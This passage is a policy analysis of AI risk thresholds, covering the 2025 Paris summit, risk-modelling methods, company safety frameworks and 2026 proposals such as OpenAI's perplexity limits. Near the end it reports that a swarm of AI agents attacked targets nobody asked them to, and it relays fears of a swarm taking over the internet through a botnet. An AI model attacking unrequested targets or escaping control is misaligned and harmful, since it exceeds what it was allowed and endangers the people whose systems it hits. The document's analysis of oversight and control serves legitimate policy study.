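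Behrens and Özcan conceded that AI safety lacked the experimental evidence available in older industries, but argued that regulators in radiology and food safety also use expert consensus to set interim limits when data are scarce. The recommendations drew on a comparison of AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation in CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*. In those industries, they argued, countries define thresholds internationally and then apply them through national regulation or treaties. So they asked each country at Paris to commit to creating a national AI regulator by the end of 2025.

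This proposal was the easiest to adopt, since its thresholds would fit into a paragraph of a summit declaration, but it was also the least exact. "Facilitate bio-synthesis" is as imprecise as "meaningfully assist", and the proposal does not make clear whether a model would have to exceed the compute limit as well as having a dangerous capability. An outsider could not have used it to decide whether a particular model exceeded the thresholds. It did include a procedure for refining the thresholds and revising them at later summits, whereas the Seoul pledge had a target date for proposals but no procedure for revising them.

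### Risk modelling since Paris

Later work has mostly focused on the second of Koessler's steps, modelling the routes to harm. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) made numerical thresholds part of a wider process for finding risks, reducing them and deciding who is accountable, in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in the month of the summit. In June 2025 an Oxford research group, AIGI (2025), proposed sorting AI systems into several risk tiers, each with its own safeguards, and repeating the classification from before training until after release. Someone still has to choose the boundaries between tiers, but a wrong choice matters less because a model just over a boundary faces somewhat stricter safeguards and not necessarily a ban.

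The most developed numerical approach is a six-step method that Malcolm Murray and colleagues published in December 2025. Jackson and colleagues summarise it in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. It is a fuller version of the worked example above. Analysts start with historical data on how often attacks happen, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Experts then estimate a range for how much an AI model with a given score on a standard test would change each number. A computer draws many random combinations of values from these ranges to produce a range for expected damage per year.

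A companion study applied this approach to cyberattacks, separately estimating the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes, the success rate at each step and the harm. AI increased the risk across attack types, in some cases by making attackers more capable and in others by letting them attack more often or allowing less skilled people to join in. A threshold based only on a model's hacking skill could miss the last two effects.

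#### Bayesian networks for cyber thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 paper by Jackson and colleagues, instead proposed Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Each point is a variable, such as how convincingly AI can write or how well email filters work, and arrows show which variables influence which. When new evidence changes one probability, the network recalculates the others. Regulators could set a limit on the final probability and track how close it gets to that limit.

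This method is appealing because it counts defence as well as attack. In one experiment that the researchers cite, 54% of recipients clicked on fully automated phishing emails tailored to them, the same rate as for emails by human experts and far above the 12% for ordinary phishing. The same study found that an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could detect phishing emails 97.25% of the time with no false alarms, an ability that a test of only the model's writing would have missed.

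So far, though, this is only a demonstration. The example network estimates whether an employee opens a malicious email, which is not a severe risk. Its designers say no standard method exists for turning a model's test results into the probabilities a network needs. Larger networks also need many more probabilities. A variable that depends on ten yes-or-no factors requires 1,024, one for each combination, and most would have to come from expert judgement.

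#### What the 2026 workshop could not settle

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which came out of a workshop of 22 experts, lists many unanswered questions. There is no consensus on the best available method. Analysts can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but they can't check AI risk models this way because the catastrophes in question haven't happened. Participants suggested testing parts of a risk model instead, for example by comparing its assumptions with the results of uplift studies.

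They also worried that many current estimates are lower bounds, because analysts can model only a few of the ways things might go wrong. This limitation is especially serious for setting thresholds, since a lower bound can show that a model exceeds the limit but not that it is safe.

Because few experts understand both AI and fields such as virology, some researchers have asked language models for the estimates instead. Jackson and colleagues report promising agreement between the models and human experts in some studies, but note that it is circular to use AI systems to estimate the risks of AI. A government would have trouble defending a legal limit based on these estimates.

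Risk models are probably more useful today for choosing between safeguards than for setting thresholds. Two models can give very different estimates of annual damage but still show that one safeguard would reduce it more than another. A government could act on that ranking now, but setting a threshold requires knowing the absolute level of damage.

### Guesswork, stated and unstated

A sceptical minister could reasonably conclude from the hundredfold range in the worked example that numerical risk thresholds are guesswork. A capability threshold would seem more honest, since testers can at least measure capabilities.

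The reply is that capability thresholds depend on the same guesses but don't show them. Raman and colleagues say that capability tests "encode risk tolerances in more implicit ways". Their own weapons threshold, for example, allows a model to raise the chance of success at one stage of an attack by up to 25 percentage points. In the invented example above, there are 0.5 attempts a year and each attempt's overall chance of success may rise by up to 0.0002. A 25-point rise at one stage would exceed that limit, making the weapons threshold too lax, if the attacker's chance of completing all the other stages were above 0.0002 ÷ 0.25, or 1 in 1,250.

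The Berkeley researchers did not claim any such figure, and they might prefer a different limit. But anyone who says that 25 points is about right is assuming something about how hard the rest of the attack is and how many people will try it. Writing those assumptions down lets other people challenge them, though it does not make them more accurate. It also helps regulators see when to change the limit, for instance if intelligence agencies begin to see more attempts.

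This reply seems right, but it doesn't justify using a risk estimate as a strict legal cut-off. A developer and a regulator could put equally defensible numbers of attempts into the same formula and reach opposite conclusions about the same model, whereas they could at least repeat an uplift study together. Numbers can also make a political choice look like a technical one, as participants in discussions at the Paris summit warned about probabilistic thresholds, according to an account on the OECD's AI policy website. The combination Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024 still seems best, which is to enforce the capability threshold and to publish the tolerable risk and the assumptions used to derive it.

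## The Paris summit of February 2025

The leaders who met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 adopted none of these proposals. Their statement from the AI Action Summit contains no threshold for severe risk, no plan to write one and no new target date. One official event, an expert session three days before the summit opened, dealt with thresholds, but there is no public sign that any government brought a proposal to it or to the summit.

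### What the leaders wrote about safety

The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has six numbered paragraphs. Much of the text concerns jobs, energy use, market concentration and access to AI in developing countries. In the fifth paragraph, the signatories "commend the role" of the Bletchley and Seoul summits in advancing cooperation on AI safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" and working on transparency. They do not mention weapons or the loss of human control, the two dangers ministers had described at Seoul.

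"Voluntary commitments" most naturally means the promises that companies made at Seoul. The phrase could be stretched to cover the governments' own pledge, but it would be odd for governments merely to "note" something they had planned to do themselves. Even on that reading, "note" is a very weak verb in a diplomatic text. An article from eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, describes it as just short of ignoring the commitments, even though the article praises the summit.

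Thresholds were already missing from drafts circulated before the summit. *Leaked*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, reproduced a draft dated 30 January with the same fifth paragraph, and pointed out that it lacked thresholds and a roadmap for developing them. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a version that officials sent to national delegations on 7 February, differs in a sentence about mapping AI governance but has the same paragraph on safety. The EU and five of the countries that signed at Seoul (France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain) had therefore received a text without thresholds before the summit began.

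France's earlier plans for the summit had sounded closer to the pledge. In June 2024 Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs, outlined a safety track that would build on the conclusions of the earlier summits, with Britain expected to play a significant role, according to IFOW's *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit* (2024). The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) names only three earlier efforts that the eventual track followed up: the network of AI safety institutes, the international scientific report and the companies' safety commitments. The list does not include the threshold pledge, which, unlike those three efforts, had no identifiable people or companies responsible for it.

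techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* highlights four of the summit's results in other areas: the International AI Safety Report, a $400 million investment in public interest AI, a 91-member coalition on AI's environmental impact, and the leaders' statement.

### Who signed

Counts of the signatories vary because the French presidency issued more than one list. The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the same names in English. Another English version, from the Élysée, lists Estonia twice, omits Cambodia, and adds organisations including the AI company Hugging Face. On the summit's second day, Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that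 the French presidency had said more countries might still join.

Of the 27 countries that made the Seoul pledge, 21 signed the Paris statement, according to the 58-country list of signatories. The EU also signed. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye did not. China, which had joined the talks in Seoul without signing the ministers' statement, signed the Paris statement.

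These figures are very weak evidence of support for thresholds. A government could sign the Paris text while favouring thresholds, or refuse to sign for unrelated reasons. Refusing to sign also did not withdraw a country from the Seoul pledge, which the Paris statement did not replace or cancel.

### The British and American refusals

Britain's explanation was at least partly about security. Lord Vallance, answering for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on 26 February, told Parliament that the government agreed with much of the declaration but felt it lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". In a second answer from the department, on 7 March, Feryal Clark added that Britain had worked hard to agree a text but could not reach agreement on every part. She also said it had signed other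 agreements at the summit, on sustainability, cybersecurity and the workforce. Twycross (2025), a minister writing to a member of the House of Lords that July, repeated both objections.

In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote that the refusal could be read as a willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley. That is possible, but none of the three ministers mentioned thresholds, and "harder questions around national security" could refer to many things besides a model that helps someone make a nerve agent. A spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, was even less specific, telling Reuters that Britain would only sign initiatives "in the UK's national interest".

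Another possible, less principled explanation is that Britain declined to sign because the United States did. When the draft leaked, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the new American administration would have no interest in signing it, and that Britain should then strongly consider not signing either. Ministers did not give this as their reason, and there is no direct evidence that it was.

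The United States offered no immediate explanation. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, American officials reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The Biden administration had signed the Seoul pledge, but Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, where his vice president announced a change of direction.

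In *Remarks*, Vance (2025) told the other leaders that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. He also argued that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

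On Vance's last point, established companies do sometimes gain from rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. Wildeford (2025) replied in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that large technology companies mostly lobby against regulation. Thresholds for severe risk also seem less open to Vance's objection than most rules, since a start-up whose model can't do anything very dangerous would never reach them. That protection would weaken as small firms became able to build models as capable as those of today's leaders.

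Vance did acknowledge dangerous capabilities, promising to work with allies to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". His concern was who has the technology, whereas the Seoul ministers had wanted to establish when a model becomes dangerous, whoever built it. An administration with Vance's priorities might still want to define such capabilities, if only to decide what to keep from its rivals, but he proposed no shared definition.

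American pressure does not seem to explain the missing thresholds. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh relays a report in *The Times* that the US had insisted on a statement with no reference to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. That list does not include thresholds, and the final text mentions both the UN and the environment, so the French organisers were evidently willing to go against US wishes on subjects they cared about.

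### The expert session at Palaiseau

On the morning of 7 February, the UK institute and the OECD held a two-hour session called "Thresholds for Frontier AI" at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris in Palaiseau. The session was part of a scientific conference linked to the summit, and the OECD listed it as an official side event. It seems to have been the only official event devoted to thresholds. Other side events covered related subjects. OECD's *Shaping the Future of AI Governance* (2025) describes one of them, a half-day on standards and risk management at its headquarters on 11 February.

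People from the nuclear and aviation industries attended the Palaiseau session, along with experts from Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), the non-profits Humane Intelligence and SaferAI, and the EU's AI Office. An account on the OECD's AI policy website lists no national government delegation, although Britain's institute was one of the hosts. The mix of companies, civil society and technical experts was close to what the Seoul ministers had in mind, but most of the 27 governments were absent.

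Participants broadly agreed that a threshold is useful when someone can test whether a model has crossed it. They pointed out that companies' safety frameworks had converged on similar dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously. They also accepted that deciding how safe is safe enough involves value judgements, and wanted governments, companies, academics, civil society and the public to have an ongoing say in it.

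They disagreed about how much to borrow from older industries. Some thought precise probability limits were hard to set for AI because the systems are new, change constantly, have many uses and come with little data on past incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. That is a fair response on novelty, but a weaker one on AI's many uses, since a reactor has only one.

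Several participants raised the problem of translating a limit on risk into a limit on capability, and the account links uncertainty about this step to the variety of ways organisations set thresholds. Participants also warned against applying the same standard to every danger, since analysts can study a long record of cybercrime but have no such record for autonomous AI. They wanted developers and governments to regularly reassess the choice of three groups of risks, because the agreement on it might partly be groupthink.

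The hosts closed with a list of open questions:

- how to measure each type of threshold, and stop developers from gaming the measurements
- how to build consensus between AI specialists and experts from other fields
- what should happen when a model crosses a threshold

These are sensible questions, but they belong at the beginning of a project. The account says the discussions "started this urgent process", almost nine months after Seoul and in the week the target date expired. It also carries the OECD's usual disclaimer, so even the points of agreement do not count as a government position.

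### Was there an unpublished proposal?

No evidence has emerged that any government privately circulated draft thresholds, though governments sometimes circulate drafts that never become public. The one document known to have been withheld appears to be about something else.

That document came from a working group on AI governance that met for seven months before the summit. The group included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the group's Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, explained that it had compiled an "AI Governance Framework" and decided not to release it. Despite its name, the framework was a review of existing initiatives, based on how the organisations running them described their own work. The group's rapporteurs felt they had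 neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to check those descriptions, so they left the review with the group's members and the officials carrying out a UN agreement on digital policy.

More than 20 states took part in the summit's track on trust, for which the AI Action Summit press kit promised results on "identifying and controlling the serious risks" that could come from malicious use of AI. That wording is closer to the Seoul pledge than anything in the leaders' statement, but none of the track's known results contains a threshold, and the press kit does not mention one.

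Besides CFG's interim thresholds, governments had a recommendation from CNAS (2024), an American think tank, to agree on thresholds for when a model needs testing before release. This would have been easier than defining severe risk, because a testing threshold can be crude. If it is set too low, the main drawback is some unnecessary tests.

### Critics and defenders

Transformer had already collected hostile reactions to the draft. Its later article, *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called the summit a "missed opportunity". The article argues that Paris should have built on Seoul's promises about thresholds but instead "ignored them entirely". That is true of the leaders' statement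 but too strong for the whole week, given the session at Palaiseau.

Ó hÉigeartaigh complained that the organisers had "excised" discussion of risk from the programme, leaving participants to present company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris and confining discussion of the International AI Safety Report to a back room. Campos and Touzet also noted that the official programme included no follow-up with the companies that had promised frameworks, although the press kit had said the summit would be an opportunity to take stock of them.

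Wildeford was glad that Britain and the US had refused to sign. He thought international summits were for governments to work out together what they want from AI developers, including clear thresholds for when a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, and said the Paris summit "didn't even take a single step in this direction".

Defenders of the summit thought the change of subject was overdue. The eTrade for all article calls it a move from speculative long-term risks to immediate ones such as jobs, consumer protection and market concentration. IFOW, a British institute that studies the future of work, had welcomed the broader agenda as early as June 2024. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, by contrast, praised the summit as the place where an American leader rejected precautionary regulation. Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy, had dismissed catastrophic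 risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence", according to Transformer.

A wider agenda was reasonable, since participants came from more than 100 countries, most of which do not build frontier AI but will feel its effects on work. This does not, however, explain why the statement omitted thresholds. It had room for one sentence setting a new date. If agreement among 100 countries was too difficult, as CSIS suggests it was on other matters, the 27 governments that made the Seoul pledge could have issued a short separate text.

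Only Bouverot's stronger claim, that the risks lack evidence, would justify dropping the subject, and that claim was hard to defend. The International AI Safety Report, which France had supported, described emerging evidence that AI could help with hacking and biological attacks. France's minister had also signed a statement at Seoul about models that might help people acquire biological weapons.

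The critics disagreed on what to do next. Campos and Touzet liked the idea of splitting future summits into two tracks, one of them for frontier AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it would be a mistake to steer the next summit, in India, back towards Bletchley's goals, and wanted a separate process confined to security risks. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for no more summits at all. Ending the summits would have removed the only forum in which the signatories had said they would take up thresholds.

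### The four tests at the deadline

Outsiders wrote threshold proposals, such as the Berkeley and CFG papers, but no signatory government is known to have helped draft one. Governments did write the safety institutes' joint statement of November 2024, but it contained no thresholds.

There is no sign that governments considered proposals before the Paris summit. The closest events, the OECD expert group's November meeting and the session at Palaiseau, were general discussions among experts. The UK government had said publicly in May 2024 that proposals would be ready "for discussion ahead of" the summit, which supports the stricter reading of the deadline.

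**Did governments identify any threshold?** Not together. The EU had its compute threshold, but its lawmakers had settled on that before the Seoul summit.

At the Paris summit, governments did not define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. The Paris statement has less on this than the Seoul one, since it names no dangerous capability.

Governments plainly missed the deadline if the pledge is read strictly, as requiring them to have discussed written proposals before the summit. They appear to have missed it even on a lenient reading, which required only that someone had written proposals by then, with some government involvement.

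The pledge's soft wording makes the failure less serious, because the ministers missed a target without breaking a firm promise. Only the proposals had a deadline, so governments could still identify thresholds and define dangerous capabilities after Paris.

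## Thresholds written by AI companies, 2024 to 2026

After Paris, the most detailed thresholds in use were those that AI companies had written for themselves. Companies had begun writing thresholds before governments pledged to do so at Seoul. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the summit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic's later review of the policy (Anthropic 2026).

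At Seoul, governments persuaded more companies to write frameworks of this kind, one day before they announced work on thresholds of their own.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted 12 published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the companies' deadline. It still counted 12 that December, when it published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten came from the original 16 signatories, and the other two came from Magic and Nvidia, which joined later.

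That left eight signatories without one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of them as having published no safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI, but METR included neither among the 12. All three Chinese signatories are among the eight.

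It is unclear whether the total had changed by December 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment of the company's February 2026 policy by the research organisation GovAI, still counted Anthropic and 11 others. The number may well have risen since, because laws in California, New York and the EU now require large developers to publish frameworks. But publishing a framework because the law requires it does not show that a company would have kept a voluntary promise.

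The number of documents also overstates what the companies did about thresholds. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the 12; the documents from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had none. A company could in principle keep its Seoul promise with another kind of threshold, such as a limit on risk. But by METR's reading, fewer than half of the 20 signatories had published the kind that most of the industry considers workable.

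The companies had also promised that in the extreme case they would not develop or deploy a model at all. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight, but only six companies had both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### The biological-weapons threshold at three companies

The Seoul ministers' phrase "meaningfully assist" left open questions that companies have had to answer. The table shows the lower of the weapons thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in the wording METR collected in December 2025. Anthropic has since restructured its policy.

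| | Anthropic, version 2.2 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | People with low to medium resources |
| With what | Making or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Developing, preparing or carrying out an attack |
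| Compared with | Not stated in the definition | The tools available in 2021 | A baseline without generative AI |
| How much help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| What the company must then do | Apply its "ASL-3" safeguards against misuse and theft of the model | Sufficiently minimise the risk before release, and have suitable security during development | Apply safeguards to the model's use and secure its weights |

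All three companies' first thresholds concern help for people who are not experts, which is sensible because such people far outnumber trained virologists. Anthropic and OpenAI put help for experts at a higher level. Anthropic's next threshold concerned help for moderately resourced state weapons programmes. OpenAI's covers a model that helps an expert create a dangerous new kind of threat, or that can do all the laboratory work itself when connected to the right equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of such a model, even if it does not plan to release it.

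The remaining differences could affect whether a given model crosses a threshold. Suppose a model can guide a chemistry graduate through growing a known pathogen but cannot help spread it. That model seems to cross OpenAI's threshold, which covers only creating the threat, but it might not cross Anthropic's, which also requires that the person be able to deploy the weapon. A model that helps with a radiological weapon would count under Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds but not under OpenAI's, which covers only biological and chemical threats.

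The Berkeley researchers warned that danger can build up unnoticed if testers compare each model only with the one before. OpenAI's 2021 baseline addresses this by comparing each model with the internet as it was before chatbots were common, however good its recent rivals are. Google DeepMind's baseline has the same effect. Meta's approach looks weaker on this point because it sets thresholds by how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which could be read as excusing help that people can get elsewhere.

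Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk threshold, because expected harm combines probability with severity. A model that added a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack killing 100,000 people would add 10 expected deaths (100,000 × 0.0001). But the definition gives no figure for "severe scale", and setting one would require knowing how often people attempt such attacks, which also caused difficulty in the earlier calculation.

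None of the three definitions sets a test score that determines whether a model has crossed the threshold. According to METR, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet by measuring how much it helped novices, how well it automated some of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how it did on a public biology benchmark. OpenAI concluded that its deep research tool, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Employees of the company that wants to release the model make these judgements, using several kinds of evidence. METR found that xAI and Magic rely more heavily on numerical benchmarks, which are easier to check but are less direct evidence of whether somebody could build a weapon.

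The three companies agree on whom to worry about and roughly what a dangerous model would do, but they have not agreed on a measurement. A government that wanted a common threshold therefore could not just copy the parts they share.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

A 2025 dispute about Google showed how hard it was to enforce even the simpler Seoul commitments. The signatories had promised to be publicly transparent about how they carried out the commitments, and to explain how outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing risks. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, labelling it experimental, and published a short safety document about three weeks later.

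In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its word. They objected to the delay and to how little Google had disclosed about outside testing. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

The parliamentarians had a good case that Google broke the spirit of the commitments. A safety document is most useful before the public starts using the model, and calling a widely available model experimental doesn't make it less capable. It is harder to say whether Google broke the letter of the commitments, because they set no deadline for publishing results and allow companies to withhold sensitive commercial information.

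Nobody was responsible for deciding whether signatories had kept their word. The British government had said in answers that July that it expected them to, but it had no penalty for companies that did not, and the bill that might have created one never appeared.

### Anthropic restructures its policy

All 12 frameworks that METR examined include a process for changing them. Some flexibility is necessary, since a threshold written for the chatbots of 2023 may not suit models that can run experiments. But the same process also lets a company change a threshold that its models are approaching.

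The most important revision so far came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which had served as a model for other companies, with version 3.0. Earlier versions described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 separates the safeguards that Anthropic plans to put in place whatever its competitors do from a more ambitious map, which matches capabilities to the safeguards that Anthropic thinks the whole industry would need. Earlier versions had combined the two.

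Anthropic also added two kinds of document:

- A **Frontier Safety Roadmap** of goals on security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic will grade its own progress in public, but describes these as goals "rather than" hard commitments.
- **Risk Reports** every three to six months, explaining what its models can do, how they might cause harm, which safeguards are working and how much risk remains. In some circumstances outside experts must review a report, though Anthropic said in February that its current models did not yet require this.

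Anthropic explained the change by describing the problems it met while applying thresholds for several years. It had found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study finishes, more powerful models are available.

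When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, including filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, and it regards them as a success. The uncertainty did more damage outside the company. Anthropic had hoped to persuade other companies and governments to act by showing them clear evidence that a model had crossed a threshold, and an uncertain result was not very persuasive.

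Anthropic also gave political reasons, writing that governments had moved slowly and come to favour competitiveness and growth, and that safety had gained little traction at the federal level in the United States.

The last reason was that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed for the most dangerous models. Anthropic had left its higher levels, ASL-4 and above, largely undefined. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights from theft. RAND judged that the strongest level of security, meant to stop priority operations by the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

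Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safeguards so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. That seems right, and admitting the problem is better than hiding it in a definition. But the resulting threshold is weaker, because Anthropic now recommends some of the most demanding safeguards to everyone but does not promise to adopt them alone.

In some cases Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, although companies had agreed in the Seoul commitments that it should be possible to assess this.

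GovAI narrowly sided with Anthropic. It thought honesty about constraints was better than keeping commitments that the company would not follow in practice, but that the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how other companies reacted. The reaction of other companies is the greater worry, because if the company best known for binding thresholds decides that it cannot keep them on its own, its competitors have an excuse to loosen theirs.

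A harsher criticism concerns the strategy behind the policy, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". The company competes at the frontier, adopts good practices, and expects others to copy them. The writer Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this induces other companies to race towards superintelligence as well, and that Anthropic's idea of the top is still "woefully inadequate".

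Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. Both keep the main parts of version 3.0, which are the recommendations for the industry, the roadmap and the Risk Reports. But a policy that goes through five versions in less than five months is hard for outsiders to follow, and even harder for governments to treat as a fixed standard.

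### What company leaders promised in September 2026

By September 2026 the heads of the largest companies were asking for more than company frameworks. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that alignment and monitoring were still too weak for laboratories to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". According to The Rundown AI, a newsletter, he wanted voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce.

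About a week later, Anthropic's chief executive published a plan to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. First, AI was increasingly speeding up AI development, which could outrun people's ability to control it. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the entire internet by building a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

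Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators lasting access to its staff and systems, much as an employee would have, so that they can check whether it follows its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first of these. Amodei wrote that it could not do the rest alone because some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, but that does not mean they accepted the evaluators.

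An outsider who doubts a company's test results can currently do little more than complain, as the dispute over Gemini showed. Embedded evaluators with enough access could at least say whether the company had followed its own rules. They would decide how much help with a weapon is too much only if someone also gave them that responsibility.

On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an independent outside evaluator should check it again, and a board committee should oversee all of this.

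The accord seems to contain no capability threshold. An auditor can confirm that a company is watching for dangerous biological skills without a standard for when those skills become severe. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law. Altman later presented OpenAI's work on capability limits as a way to advance the development of standards. Trump told reporters that, for the time being, the accord was morally binding and AI companies should police themselves.

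In November, Amodei (2026) called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He outlined a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a broader mechanism for slowing progress at the frontier. Anthropic had by then started working with embedded evaluators. Amodei still opposed a complete pause, which he considered infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

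### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

On 30 November, OpenAI made a more specific proposal for a shared threshold. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wanted laboratories to agree on a series of limits. A company could pass each one only after showing that it had enough safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

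They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had argued for this measure eight days earlier and published OpenAI's own figures.

Perplexity works as follows. A language model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. Testers record the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens, the average error, which engineers call the loss, is:

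loss = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p* over all the tokens

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8 to the four correct tokens in a sequence. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options. A better model has a lower score, and a perfect one would score 1.

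Pachocki argues that today's AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, an enormous amount of data. If that is right, a model's perplexity after this first stage of training, known as pretraining, is a good single measure of its underlying capability.

As a threshold, perplexity lies somewhere between training compute and dangerous capabilities. It is a number, so a company can tell fairly precisely whether its model has passed a limit, which Anthropic could not always do with its biological thresholds. Developers also keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of computation, and a perplexity limit would catch these gains, unlike a compute threshold. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, made this point in an exchange quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR's Ajeya Cotra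 also called perplexity a natural measure to track and build limits around.

#### What perplexity misses

Companies do much of their training after pretraining, but perplexity as OpenAI measures it doesn't reflect any of that training. One example is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward it for good results.

Mowshowitz points out that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.2 differs little in perplexity from GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training and from models that learned to reason at length. If companies had agreed in 2023 to stop a little beyond GPT-4's perplexity, they could still have made nearly all of that progress.

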